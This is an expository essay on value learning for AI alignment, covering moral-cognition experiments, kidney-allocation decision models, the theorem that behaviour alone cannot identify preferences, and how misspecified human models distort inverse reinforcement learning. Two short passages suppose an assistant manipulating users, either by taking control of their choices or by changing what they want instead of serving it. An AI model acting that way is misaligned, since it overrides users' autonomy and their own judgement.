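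All the models did almost perfectly on the easy stories. On the hard ones, their accuracy was low when they were told to follow rules and nearly perfect when they were told to simulate bargaining, but bargaining produced the longest answers. The researchers also told the models to choose between the two methods based on the stakes and how unusual the case was. The models then mostly used rules for easy stories and tended towards bargaining for hard ones. Their answers were shorter than with bargaining alone and more accurate than with rules alone. The smallest model, o4-mini, gained the most from being told to choose.

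But the researchers set the correct answers themselves, using mutual benefit as the standard. They counted breaking the rule as right in every hard story and wrong in every easy one. A model that scores well after being told to maximise mutual benefit has shown that it can follow that instruction. The test did not examine whether the people in the stories would have agreed.

### "What if everyone did that?"

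The evidence that people reason in these ways comes from psychology. In 2024 Sydney Levine, Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues reported that people's judgements about when someone may break a rule sometimes fit a simulated bargain better than they fit accounts based only on rules or outcomes. *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a review of such research, also treats universalisation as a form of contractualist reasoning, because universalising resembles working out what everyone could agree to.

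In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (2020), Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested universalisation with a story about 20 holidaymakers who fish in a lake. A new hook would let each of them catch many more fish. If fewer than three people use it, nothing bad happens, but if more than seven do, the fish population collapses. John wants to use the hook. He knows that nobody else will, so he would harm no one by using it, and no rule forbids it.

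When nobody else was interested in the hook, 76% of participants said John could use it. When all the others wanted it but held back to protect the fish, 44% said so. The actual consequences were the same in both versions, so participants who considered only those consequences should have given the same answer in both.

The researchers' model of these judgements has the same S-shaped curve as the Boltzmann-rational model:

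P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(U(0) − U(n)) + b))

Here n is the number of people who would do the act if they felt free to, U(n) is everyone's welfare if all n of them did it, s is how strongly welfare affects the judgement, and b is a general leaning towards or against calling acts acceptable. Counting only interested people avoids the absurd conclusion that becoming a dentist is wrong because society would collapse if everyone did it. Hardly anyone wants to become a dentist, so the freedom to do so does no harm.

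To test whether participants were simply taking the others' restraint as a sign of a social norm, the researchers wrote two versions in which all the others refused the hook out of commitment to traditional fishing. When widespread use would destroy the fish, 51% of participants found John's use acceptable, compared with 93% when it would do no damage. In another experiment, John ran a tour boat and would lose nothing if the fish died out, but participants still objected more when many people were interested in using the hook. They seem to have been thinking of everyone's welfare and not just John's.

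These are averages, and most individuals did not respond in this way. When 350 people judged the story with six different numbers of interested fishermen, 55% always found John's act acceptable and 18% never did. Only 27% changed their answer depending on the number, mostly around the point where the fish population would collapse. The researchers excluded another 350 people for failing questions about the story, which makes the true share harder to estimate.

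Children aged 4 to 11 showed a similar average difference in their first judgements of simpler stories. But of the 180 who judged two stories, 143 gave the same answer to both, 26 changed in the predicted direction, and 11 changed in the opposite direction.

Resource-rational contractualism predicts that people will use different methods for different cases. Here, people used different methods for the same case, so a designer who wants to copy human moral reasoning also has to choose whose reasoning to copy.

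### How people say they choose between patients

In a more open-ended study, Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 American adults. The participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee and explained their reasons as they chose between pairs of kidney patients.

Half of the interviewees used thresholds or otherwise transformed the facts they were given. One considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many, reasoning that a child losing a parent is an enormous harm whether there is one child or two. Another tallied points. One patient got three, for having more dependents, more years to gain and a normal weight, and the other got two, for working hours and time on the waiting list. In a hard case, one interviewee went by years of life gained and another by time on the waiting list, and they chose different patients. Some also let one fact change the importance of another, for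 example by counting children only if they were young.

Many AI researchers model such choices with a linear score, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results. A linear score gives a second child as much weight as the first. For the interviewee who cared only whether someone had dependents, not how many, it will give the first child too little weight, the second too much, or both.

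However, interviews are imperfect evidence of how people decide. Most participants said that weighing features described their approach well, but they could not give precise weights, and many confused how they had chosen with the policy they would recommend. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right, though none mentioned its position as a reason.

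### Editing the facts, then combining them

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built a model that can learn such rules from choices. It first edits each feature, for example by turning the number of dependents into "none" or "some", and then combines the edited features into a decision. They derive this structure from axioms, which in words are:

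1. The order in which the patients appear makes no difference.
2. The probability of choosing A over C follows from the probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C.
3. For any patient and any probability between 0 and 1, there is another patient against whom the person would choose the first with that probability.
4. The effect of changing two features together follows from the effects of changing each one alone. A looser version lets certain features, such as dependents, alter how the person treats the others.

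If these hold, the probability of choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = σ(score(A) − score(B))

where a patient's score is the sum of their edited features and σ is an S-shaped curve. With the usual choice of σ, this is the rule that RLHF uses. If the model also leaves every feature in proportion to its original value, it becomes logistic regression, a standard linear method. The new part is the editing.

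The first axiom rules out position bias, so the model describes a slightly idealised person. The third axiom cannot hold exactly in practice. In the first of the researchers' two data sets, patients differed on four features with three possible values each, which allows only 81 different patients and therefore a limited number of probabilities. Researchers can still fit the model to such data, but the proof does not strictly cover it.

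The data came from 15 people who made about 383 choices each and another 40 who made about 330 each. Cousins and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person, using 70% of their choices and testing it on the rest. For one participant in the first group, known as P4, three methods gave different pictures:

| What the method found about P4 | Two-stage model | Logistic regression | Decision tree |
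|---|---|---|---|
| Dependents and alcohol use matter most | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Past crimes hardly matter | Yes | Yes | No |
| Years of life gained matter only if the patient has no dependents | Yes | No | Yes |
| The first dependent matters much more than the second | Yes | No | Yes |
| Thresholds apply to alcohol use and years gained, depending on dependents | Yes | No | No |
| Accuracy on held-out choices | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

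The two-stage model's description is more detailed and easy to discuss with P4. Its lead over logistic regression is only two choices in a hundred, and across all participants the lead almost disappears:

| Method | 15 participants | 40 participants | 5 simulated deciders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Flexible additive model | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
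| Neural network | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Decision tree | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

### Why accuracy cannot identify the process

The near-tie is encouraging for anyone who wants a readable model, because the added detail did not reduce accuracy. But it is weak evidence that the two-stage model captures how people think. When every important feature favours the same patient, almost any sensible procedure gives the same answer, so we cannot use those choices to distinguish between the procedures.

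The simulated deciders are a better test, because the researchers wrote their rules and could check what the model recovered. One decider gave a point each for more years of life gained, having any dependents and waiting over six years, with some random noise. The model found the jumps at the first dependent and at six years. But its average lead over the flexible additive model and the neural network was only 0.01 to 0.02, and the researchers had based the rules on the kind of heuristics the model was designed to capture.

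Even if a model predicted people's choices perfectly, that would not show that it reasons as they do. Suppose a woman choosing between two patients first asks whether each has children. If they are alike in this, she asks whether each would gain more than ten years of life, and if they are still alike, whether each has waited over six years. A second woman gives 4 points for children, 2 for the years of life and 1 for the wait, and chooses the patient with the higher total. Since 4 is more than 2 + 1, the two women make the same choice for every possible pair of patients, so no one could tell from their choices which of them adds up points.

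Other evidence might show how the first woman decides. She should answer faster when only one patient has children, and eye tracking could show whether she looks at the other facts. Cousins and colleagues call for studies of whether people understand and trust the learned models.

The difference between the two women does not matter for predicting choices between familiar kinds of patients, but it would if the hospital added a fourth fact, such as the chance that the transplant fails. The first woman might put this fact at the top of her list, while the second might give it 3 points, and their choices would then differ.

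### Copying the faults as well

One objection is that a system that copies human moral reasoning will also copy its faults. Several of the interviewees in the kidney study hoped that AI would be free of human bias, and some suspected that they favoured parents because of their own experience of parenthood. Others feared that an AI system would lack empathy.

Some shortcuts, like loss aversion, are hard to class as errors. One interviewee ignored the difference between one child and two for a moral reason, but someone else might ignore it because they were tired. A model could learn the same threshold from either person's choices. People sometimes answer the same kidney question differently on different days. Cousins and colleagues ask whether a system should follow the process people actually use or an idealised version of it, and see merit in both.

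Contractualists can reply that their standard is the agreement the affected people would reach, and that an AI system should copy a human habit of thought only where it approximates that agreement well. Levine and colleagues describe a town that bans noise after 10 p.m. If all the neighbours have agreed to a late New Year's Eve party, enforcing the ban helps nobody, and a system that knew of their agreement could recommend an exception. With enough computing power, a system could simulate a negotiation more fully than people have time to, so it might come closer to the ideal agreement than they do. A bias against some group should also do less damage when the simulated negotiation represents that group properly.

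This answers the charge of copying faults well, but the result then depends on how designers define the ideal agreement. Suppose a kidney would give one patient 20 more years of life or another patient 10. Whoever misses out gains nothing, so Nash's product is zero either way and cannot be used to rank the two options. The patients could instead agree to a lottery in which the first wins with probability p. The product of their expected gains is then 20p × 10(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. They would therefore toss a coin, even if the first patient stood to gain 40 years.

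Now suppose they bargain before learning which patient each of them will be. Each expects 5 + 5p years, so both would agree to give the kidney to the patient who gains more. Most of the interviewees also thought years gained should count. Levine and colleagues' instructions for simulated bargaining give the bargainers perfect information about the case, which supports the coin toss, though they also mention bargaining behind a "veil of ignorance" as a method. Choosing between these methods requires a normative assumption about what the patients should know when they bargain.

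## The view that no description of the mind settles what people value

No experiment on moral reasoning could settle whether the two kidney patients should bargain before or after learning which patient each of them is. Sceptics think every attempt to infer values eventually depends on a choice like this. They accept that psychologists and neuroscientists may one day fully describe people's behaviour and the processes behind it, but they think even that description would not identify which parts are a person's values and which are mistakes.

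### One set of choices, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, gave this view a mathematical form. They describe a person as a pair consisting of a planner and a reward function. The reward function gives every possible action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, a complete rule for what the person would do in each situation. All of the person's good sense and all of their biases belong to the planner. An observer sees only the policy, and a pair is a possible explanation of it if

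planner(reward function) = policy

Suppose the woman with the student loan repays it instead of saving, lends a friend money instead of refusing, and declines a lottery ticket. Each of the three pairs below produces all three choices. The first number in each cell is the reward for what she did, and the second is the reward for the alternative.

| What she did | Planner that picks the highest reward | Planner that picks the lowest reward | Planner that follows a fixed habit |
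|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid the loan | 0.6 against 0.2 | −0.6 against −0.2 | 0 against 0 |
| Lent her friend money | 0.5 against −0.3 | −0.5 against 0.3 | 0 against 0 |
| Declined the lottery ticket | 0.1 against −0.4 | −0.1 against 0.4 | 0 against 0 |

With the rational planner, she does what she wants each time. With the anti-rational planner, she wants to save, refuse her friend and gamble, but does the opposite each time. With the habit, she wants nothing. An experimenter can often expose an ordinary habit by changing the situation and seeing whether the behaviour changes, but that would not work here because this habit covers everything she would ever do, including her responses to the experimenter's changes.

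Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any policy. Their proof, which they call trivial, combines an arbitrary reward function with a planner that returns the person's actual policy whatever reward function it receives. The theorem does not make all pairs of planner and reward function equally plausible. But it does mean that the reason for dismissing an anti-rational planner, which chooses actions that minimise reward, must come from something other than the person's behaviour.

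More behaviour would not help. Both pairs make everything she does equally probable, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative probability unchanged:

P(rational pair | behaviour) / P(anti-rational pair | behaviour) = P(rational pair) / P(anti-rational pair)

A system that initially assigns the pairs equal probability will still do so after a million observations. Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities in reward inference. Some are harmless, such as whether a constant has been added to every reward, and others disappear if the system can observe someone choosing optimally in enough different environments. This one remains in every environment because the pairs always predict the same behavior.

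### The cost of acting on the wrong pair

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the theorem, compares it with a problem in physics. The post imagines a rival to general relativity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's theory predicts. No evidence could favour Einstein's theory over this one, but physicists can ignore the problem because both theories make the same predictions. An AI system that acts on people's values can't ignore it. One commenter imagines a system that treats a man's coffee drinking as a mistake and helps him to stop. Another system might treat his not taking heroin as the mistake, on the grounds that he would behave as if he wanted it once he had tried it.

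Armstrong and Mindermann measure the damage as regret, which in this technical sense is not a feeling. It is the difference between the most reward that anyone could have obtained and the reward that the chosen policy obtains:

regret = best possible reward − reward obtained

If the rational pair is the true one, the best choices in the table are worth 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.2 to the woman. An assistant that believed the anti-rational pair would save her money, turn away her friend and buy the ticket, for a total value of 0.2 − 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.5. The regret is 1.7, the largest possible for these three decisions.

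Compromising does not solve the assistant's problem, because its regret under the rational pair's rewards and its regret under the opposite rewards always add up to 1.7, so at least one of them is 0.85 or more. In 2017 Tom Everitt and colleagues proved more generally that for any policy there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the maximum. This result concerns only the worst case. If the assistant gave the anti-rational pair a probability of one in a million, its expected loss from ignoring that pair would be negligible, but it would need a reason for choosing that probability.

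### Why preferring simpler explanations does not help

Scientists faced with several explanations that fit the data usually prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. They then argue as follows:

1. A program that produces a pair can also produce the policy, by applying the planner to the reward function. This takes only a little extra code, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy.
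2. A program that produces the policy needs only a little extra code to produce an artificial pair. One such pair is the fixed habit with no reward. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward.
3. These artificial pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.
4. Putting a minus sign on both the planner and the reward function of any pair also takes little code, so the true pair and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

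The artificial pair that rewards whatever the person does implies that nobody ever makes a mistake, so the smoker wants every cigarette and also wants to express regret afterwards.

The argument depends on how much code counts as "a little". A program's length varies with the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could invent a language in which the true pair is the shortest of all. They limit their result to "reasonable" languages, but computer scientists have not agreed on what makes a language reasonable. Small differences in length can also matter, because the usual way of turning simplicity into a probability halves a pair's probability for each extra bit of code. Ten extra bits make a pair about a thousand times less likely. That might be enough to separate the true pair from its opposite, but the true pair might not be the shorter one. In reviews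 published by NeurIPS (2018), one referee of an earlier draft asked for an upper limit on the extra code, because a large allowance would let an enormous number of pairs count as nearly the simplest.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that the true pair is much more complex than the artificial ones. A realistic planner has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The planner would have to include that difference and many others.

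This part of the argument is weaker, because a person's policy is also extremely complicated. The shortest program that produces it may feed something like human values into something like a human planner, in which case the true pair would be among the simplest. The same referee thought the conjecture was probably right but needed more rigorous support. Even if it is false, the true pair still has an opposite that is about as simple.

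### How much a designer has to assume

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that reward inference needs normative assumptions. They see this as an instance of David Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" without further premises. But they hope that a few such assumptions, combined with enough data, will suffice, and they call Shah and colleagues' attempt to learn the planner and the rewards together a promising start.

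Suppose a designer assumes that the woman prefers helping her friend to refusing. This excludes the anti-rational pair and the habit with no reward, but not a habit combined with a reward function that ranks helping above refusing and saving above repaying. The designer also needs an assumption about the planner, for example that she usually does what she most wants. Her repaying the loan then counts as evidence that she prefers to repay it, and collecting more data on her choices becomes useful again.

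An AI system can therefore learn a great deal about people's values once it has assumptions of this kind, but it cannot use people's behaviour to check whether those assumptions are right.

### Assumptions that people already share

People constantly infer one another's goals and often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann reason that people must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation. Psychologists could try to describe these assumptions. When the participants in Evans and colleagues' experiments attributed Alice's stop at the doughnut shop to temptation, they were using some rule to tell a lapse from a preference. A designer who knew that rule could build it into an AI model.

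This seems promising for easy cases, since hardly anyone would say that the digits of a social security number are part of what makes chocolate valuable. But people disagree about what counts as a mistake. In 1984 the psychologist Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

People even disagree about choices between simple gambles. In a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais, you first choose between £1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of £1 million, a 10% chance of £5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. You then choose between an 11% chance of £1 million and a 10% chance of £5 million. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of £5 million in the second. Standard decision theory counts this combination as inconsistent, because the second choice is the same as the first with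 an 89% chance of £1 million removed from both options. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people in 1974 which answers were rational, people disagreed, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Psychologists who tried to describe people's shared assumptions would therefore find several sets of them, and a designer would still have to choose one.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that resource rationality might succeed where simplicity fails. Finding the worst option takes as much thought as finding the best, so a person who made good use of limited thought would have no reason to plan anti-rationally. This gives a reason to prefer the true pair to its opposite. But it assumes that people are mostly good at getting what they want, which is an attractive assumption but still a normative one. Armstrong and Mindermann also doubt that the approach is practical.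 They think explaining biases as good use of limited thought in our ancestors' environments would require human goals to be roughly the same as evolution's, which they are not.

### Whether regret and correction count as evidence

The smoker regrets each cigarette, and the woman with the loan might change her answer once someone explains the interest rates. Evidence like this seems directly relevant to which choices were mistakes.

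Sceptics reply that a policy already covers everything a person would say as well as do. An observer could explain the smoker's regret by supposing that they enjoy smoking and want other people to think they don't. Taking the regret at face value is a further assumption, and *Normative assumptions*, another post on planners and rewards, lists "stated regret is accurate" as an example. It then considers extending the idea to other things people say. This broader assumption needs exceptions, which somebody has to choose, because people also apologise out of politeness and praise presents they dislike.

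Correction raises a similar difficulty. Most of us would trust the woman's answer more after the explanation than before it. But an explanation can also put pressure on someone, and then their earlier answer may be the better guide to what they value.

The evidence can still be useful. A system that assumes stated regret is usually accurate can learn something about the smoker that it could never learn by counting cigarettes. But it should be clear that this assumption comes from the designer, not from the smoker's behaviour.

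*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* summarises a later proposal in which Armstrong makes such decisions openly. The system would collect many small preferences, each tied to the mental model the person was using at the time, sort them into levels, and combine them from the top level down. If a smoker's wish to be free of a craving ranks above the craving, that wish would help determine how much the next cigarette counts. This ranking seems sensible, but it is a decision about which of the smoker's conflicting desires should take priority.

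Similar decisions determine what counts as manipulation. If an advertisement leads someone to buy a product, a system that assumes buyers are always rational will infer that the person wanted it, while a system that allows for advertisements overriding people's judgement may infer that they did not. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the second approach is also risky, because an assistant that is confident it knows what an irrational person wants can increase that person's reward by taking control of their choices.

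### Looking inside the decision

The theorem concerns behaviour, so it does not cover evidence about how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker game to illustrate how such evidence could help. Alice has a very strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but her opponent, Bob, has been playing with great confidence. She calls his bet, an action that fits two opposite goals. She may want money and have concluded from the cards that she will probably win, or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he will probably win.

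Someone who knew what procedure she was following could tell the two cases apart, because she estimates her chances from the cards in one and from Bob's behaviour in the other. Eye tracking or response times might show which information she used, so cognitive science could contribute more than the theorem alone suggests.

But Armstrong and Mindermann can read Alice's procedure only because they wrote it, with labels such as "probability of winning". A brain has no such labels, so researchers have to work out what each signal represents and then decide which signals to treat as goals. The rats that Berridge studied had separate systems for craving and pleasure, and finding both did not settle which one an assistant should serve.

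### Goal inference with unlimited data

Paul Christiano, who was first author on the 2017 paper on learning from comparisons of video clips, reached a similar conclusion without a theorem. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, he describes the "easy goal inference problem." A system has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, and it has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He considered even this problem wide open.

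Researchers normally prefer whichever model predicts more accurately, but Christiano argues that a perfectly accurate model of a person would only allow a system to do what that person would do. To do better, the system has to know which parts of the person's behaviour to keep and which to discard as mistakes. In Christiano's words, this model of the person's errors "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair", and predictive accuracy can't be used to tell which parts are mistakes. He also doesn't expect a description of human imperfections to be any easier to write than a complete description of human behaviour.

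How serious this problem is depends on what a system is for. Christiano accepts that simple models of human error work in narrow tasks such as driving, where people come close to rational behaviour, but he doubts that such models will work for designing a city or running a company. A system that only has to match a human expert can avoid the problem by imitating one.

Christiano accepts that enough progress in cognitive science might produce an answer, but he thinks scientists are more likely to reply, "Your question wasn't well defined." If someone did find a principled answer to what the brain is optimising, he expects it would be something like reproductive success, which nobody wants an assistant to pursue. His argument is a judgement about where research is heading, so it carries less weight than a proof. Still, psychologists have since trained models of human choice on millions of decisions,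 and these models fit his description because researchers selected them for accuracy.

### Preferences without reasons

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are sceptical for a different reason. They argue that even if the mathematical difficulties disappeared and a system knew all of a person's preferences, it would still lack an adequate account of that person's values.

A preference ranks two options without giving the reason. The ranking may reflect what someone tends to choose, what they like, or what they judge best overall. People arrive at preferences by applying richer concepts, such as health, beauty or honesty, which both describe a thing and evaluate it. To decide whether an act is helpful, for instance, they estimate what the other person is trying to do and judge whether the act furthers it. A system that has learned only the resulting rankings may go wrong in a new situation, as with the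 verdicts on kidney patients.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose modelling a decision in three stages:

1. **Evaluate.** The person judges the options separately by each value that matters to them. The woman might compare repaying and saving first by how much money each leaves her with, and then by how much peace of mind.
2. **Commensurate.** She weighs these judgements against each other in the light of her situation. She may find that she can't, and then some options stay unranked.
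3. **Decide.** She acts on whatever ranking she has.

The proposal keeps her reasons separate, so a system could predict that a fall in interest rates would change the first comparison more than the second. But it still has the identification problem, because three hidden stages give an observer more ways to explain the same choice than a planner and a reward function do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that decisions alone may not be enough to recover the concepts behind them. They suggest drawing on language models, which seem to learn much about how people use evaluative words.

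Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry that a catalogue of biases is only as good as current psychology. Armstrong and Mindermann give a reason to share this worry. They note that researchers discovered many biases only recently, which suggests that people have a poor intuitive grasp of their own irrationality.

### Norms for an AI system's role

People's preferences also change as they learn, reflect, take up new ways of life and adapt to what is available to them. Asking people what they prefer may itself help form their preferences. Some of these changes make a person better informed, and a system could try to anticipate what they would want if they knew more. Other changes do not, such as when someone stops wanting an education because nobody would let them have one. An assistant that served only that person's present preferences would not try to help them get an education. It might also be easier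 for such an assistant to change what people want than to satisfy them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that designers should align an AI system with norms suited to its social role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those norms. For a general-purpose assistant, they suggest the ideal of a good assistant, which would admit uncertainty about what the user wants, leave hard choices to the user and respect other people's interests. It would explain the two interest rates to the woman with the loan and ask what debt means to her, without trying to work out the one correct decision on her behalf.

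They point out that RLHF already works somewhat like this. The raters who trained OpenAI's model judged how well an answer followed instructions, not which answer they would personally like to receive. On this reading, their ratings are evidence about a standard of good assistance, and the reward model does not describe anyone's private desires.

This reduces the sceptics' problem, because a designer who states the standard openly no longer has to infer it from behaviour. But the assistant still has to learn what each user is trying to do, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept, and that requires some model of how users make mistakes. People also disagree about what good assistance involves. One user may want a firm recommendation about the loan, while another would find it intrusive.

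### What this leaves for psychologists

Once people have agreed on a standard, psychologists can measure how far judgements depart from it. Suppose raters are told to choose the more accurate of two answers. Researchers could plant known errors in some answers, vary length and position, and count how often a long answer wins despite being wrong. Those votes would be mistakes by the standard the raters had accepted, so a designer could correct for them without first deciding whether people are right to enjoy long answers.

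Psychologists could also study the assumptions people use to interpret one another, and how these vary between cultures. Designers would then know which assumptions most users would recognise and which would seem strange to some. Experiments on how people weigh money against security, or refuse to, would help an assistant distinguish a user who faces a hard choice from one who has chosen carelessly.

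## How far a wrong model of people distorts the values inferred

Psychologists' descriptions of people will be only approximately right, so their usefulness for reward inference depends on how much small mistakes in them distort the inferred values. If a small mistake can ruin those values, an imperfect psychology is of little use, even to a designer who has stated every normative assumption openly. If the distortion shrinks along with the mistake, each advance in psychology should help AI systems work out what people want. Researchers have proved results supporting both possibilities for misspecification, the mismatch between the human model a system assumes and how people actually choose.

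### A tiny bias that ruins the inference

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The discouraging result applies when people choose from a continuous range of actions. For any human model and any record of actions, Hong and colleagues can construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, but whose true reward function is very far from the one the system infers.

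Suppose a woman can set a dial anywhere between 0 and 1, and she wants it near 0. She also has a fixation on a tiny stretch of the dial next to 1, which makes each exact setting there more likely than any exact setting elsewhere. The stretch is so narrow that she rarely sets the dial there, so a model that leaves out the fixation describes her behavior almost perfectly. But if the only recorded action is a setting of 1, a system using that model concludes that she wants the dial at 1.

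Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because the bias would have to affect exactly the actions that the observer happened to record. The construction also does not apply to a rater who can only choose A or B.

### When the damage is proportionate

Their encouraging result needs two assumptions. First, exactly one reward function fits the data best when the system has the correct human model. Second, the probability of each action must respond smoothly to the rewards, with a single peak. If raising the reward for chocolate has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must not make them more likely to choose vanilla again. (The technical name is strong log-concavity.) Then

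expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × error in the human model

where c measures how sharply the choice probabilities respond to the rewards. The error in the human model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that the true and the assumed rules give to the person's choices.

The student-loan example shows how the bound works. Answer A's merits gave it a lead of 0.90, but people picked it 80% of the time when it appeared first, so the system inferred a lead of 1.39. With a lead of 0.90, the Boltzmann-rational model predicts that people would pick A 71% of the time. The divergence between 80% and 71% is about 0.021. If merit alone can give leads only between −2 and 2, the 0.49 added by appearing first can raise the lead to about 2.5. That makes c about 0.07, so the bound allows an error of up to 0.77, compared with the actual error of 0.49.

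The bound can also be too loose to help. For a person who discounts the future too steeply, Hong and colleagues show that the error in the human model is at most

2 × number of actions × largest reward × difference in discount factors / ((1 − assumed factor) × (1 − true factor))

With five actions, a maximum reward of 4, an assumed factor of 0.98 and a true factor of 0.95, this comes to 1,200. In the paper's grid tests, the unknown reward had to lie between 1 and 4, so the squared error could not exceed 9, and the guarantee would rule nothing out unless c were very large.

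Whether people meet the second assumption depends on the task. Comparisons between two answers meet it if choices follow the Boltzmann-rational rule and the rewards stay within limits. Planning can break it, as it plausibly does for Beth, who took the long way round to avoid the doughnut shop. If she cared little for doughnuts, she would take the short route past the shop, since it would not tempt her. If she cared somewhat more, she would avoid it. If she loved doughnuts most of all, she would take the short route again to buy one. The short route becomes less likely and then more likely as the value of doughnuts rises, which the assumption rules out. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample in which a nearly optimal planner on a three-by-three grid moves up when a reward is low or high but not when it is in between.

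### Tests with simulated and real people

Hong and colleagues first simulated people moving around three 8-by-4 grids. A goal was worth 3, a nearer stopping point was worth 1, and 30% of moves went in the wrong direction. Some of these people underestimated how often this would happen, and others were short-sighted. The researchers then simulated players landing a spacecraft in a game, and the system had to infer where the landing pad was. These players misjudged the effect of their engines or had not finished learning to play. In all these tests, small errors in the model of the person came with small errors in the inferred reward.

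In the last test, 10 people played the landing game, and the researchers trained one program to imitate them all. The players tended not to allow properly for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers changed the assumed human model in steps from a nearly optimal player to the imitation program, the inferred position of the pad became steadily more accurate.

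Some improvement was inevitable because the last step gave the system the model that had produced the data. The test was still informative because no small remaining error caused a sudden failure. But it pooled ten people into one player with one unknown number to infer, a much simpler task than learning what someone values.

### Rewards that are close but rank everything backwards

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) criticise both Hong and colleagues' assumptions and the way they measured error. They argue that in most real cases, many reward functions fit the data equally well. Two reward functions can also be numerically close but rank all policies in opposite orders, for example when all the rewards are near zero. Skalse and Abate's own measure compares rankings, and is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies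 alike, 1 when they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 when they are unrelated.

By this measure, if the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, the worst-case distance is at least 0.5 for every standard human model, so none can guarantee a good result. The same holds for a slight error about how the person's actions affect the world. For models in which behaviour varies continuously with rewards, including the Boltzmann-rational one, an arbitrarily small change in observed behaviour can produce a distance close to 1.

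A small error in the assumed discount factor can distort the inferred rewards enough to reverse a decision. Suppose a course of treatment has a reward of −975 today and 1,000 tomorrow. A man with a discount factor of 0.98 values it at −975 + 980 = 5, so he accepts. A system that assumes a factor of 0.99 might infer rewards of −985 and 1,000, which also give a total of −985 + 990 = 5. If an assistant later uses those rewards with the correct factor of 0.98, it values the treatment at −985 + 980 = −5 and turns it down for him.

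The reversal happens because two large rewards nearly cancel. A designer who knew the size of either reward could rule out the reversal. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions may avoid some of their negative results, and that a single bad case violates their definition of robustness. Their theorems show that an almost correct model does not guarantee accuracy without further assumptions, but not how often such a model fails.

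*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proved that a Boltzmann-rational model with the wrong β, the parameter for how reliably a person chooses better actions, still ranks policies correctly if the same β applies everywhere. It also proved that the model identifies the best actions whenever the person takes them more often than any others, whatever the pattern of their mistakes. A model that assumes perfect choice is not robust to such mistakes.

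In the loan example, A won more than half the time in either position, so a system with data from only one order would still correctly infer that people prefer A. If A's merits had given it a lead of only 0.30, it would have won 45% of the time when it appeared second, and a system with data from only that order would have wrongly inferred that people prefer B.

### The person who never sees the distant reward

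Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated eight kinds of departure from perfect planning, including short-sightedness, optimism, loss aversion and an exaggerated sense of control. They measured how much probability a system gave to a person's true rewards after watching the person act.

One of their worlds is a five-by-five sheet of ice with holes and two rewards, each worth between 0 and 4. Suppose the far reward is worth 4. A perfect planner goes around a hole to reach it whether the near reward is worth 0 or 1, so an observer can't tell which value the near reward has. A person who plans only five moves ahead takes the near reward if it is worth anything. An observer who knows how far ahead this person plans can therefore tell whether the near reward is worth 0 or 1.

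The same habit misleads an observer who does not know about it. For example, someone who plans at most four moves ahead might walk to a near reward worth 1 because the far reward, worth 4, is too many moves away. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can treat this as a single choice between the two rewards. We also assume that the observer knows the near reward is worth 1 and initially considers the far reward equally likely to be worth 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, with a probability of 20% each.

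| Value of the far reward | Probability that a Boltzmann-rational person (β = 1) picks the near one | System's belief after one walk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 44% |
| 1 | 50% | 30% |
| 2 | 27% | 16% |
| 3 | 12% | 7% |
| 4 (the truth) | 5% | 3% |

The correct model of this person would leave the probability of each possible value at 20%, because they would have walked to the near reward whatever their values. A model that assumes Boltzmann rationality lowers the probability of the true value to 3%, and a second identical walk lowers it to 0.3%, so inference would have been more accurate without the observations. Chan and colleagues found that this can also happen in their simulations, and that using the wrong model harmed inference far more than the differences between kinds of irrationality did.

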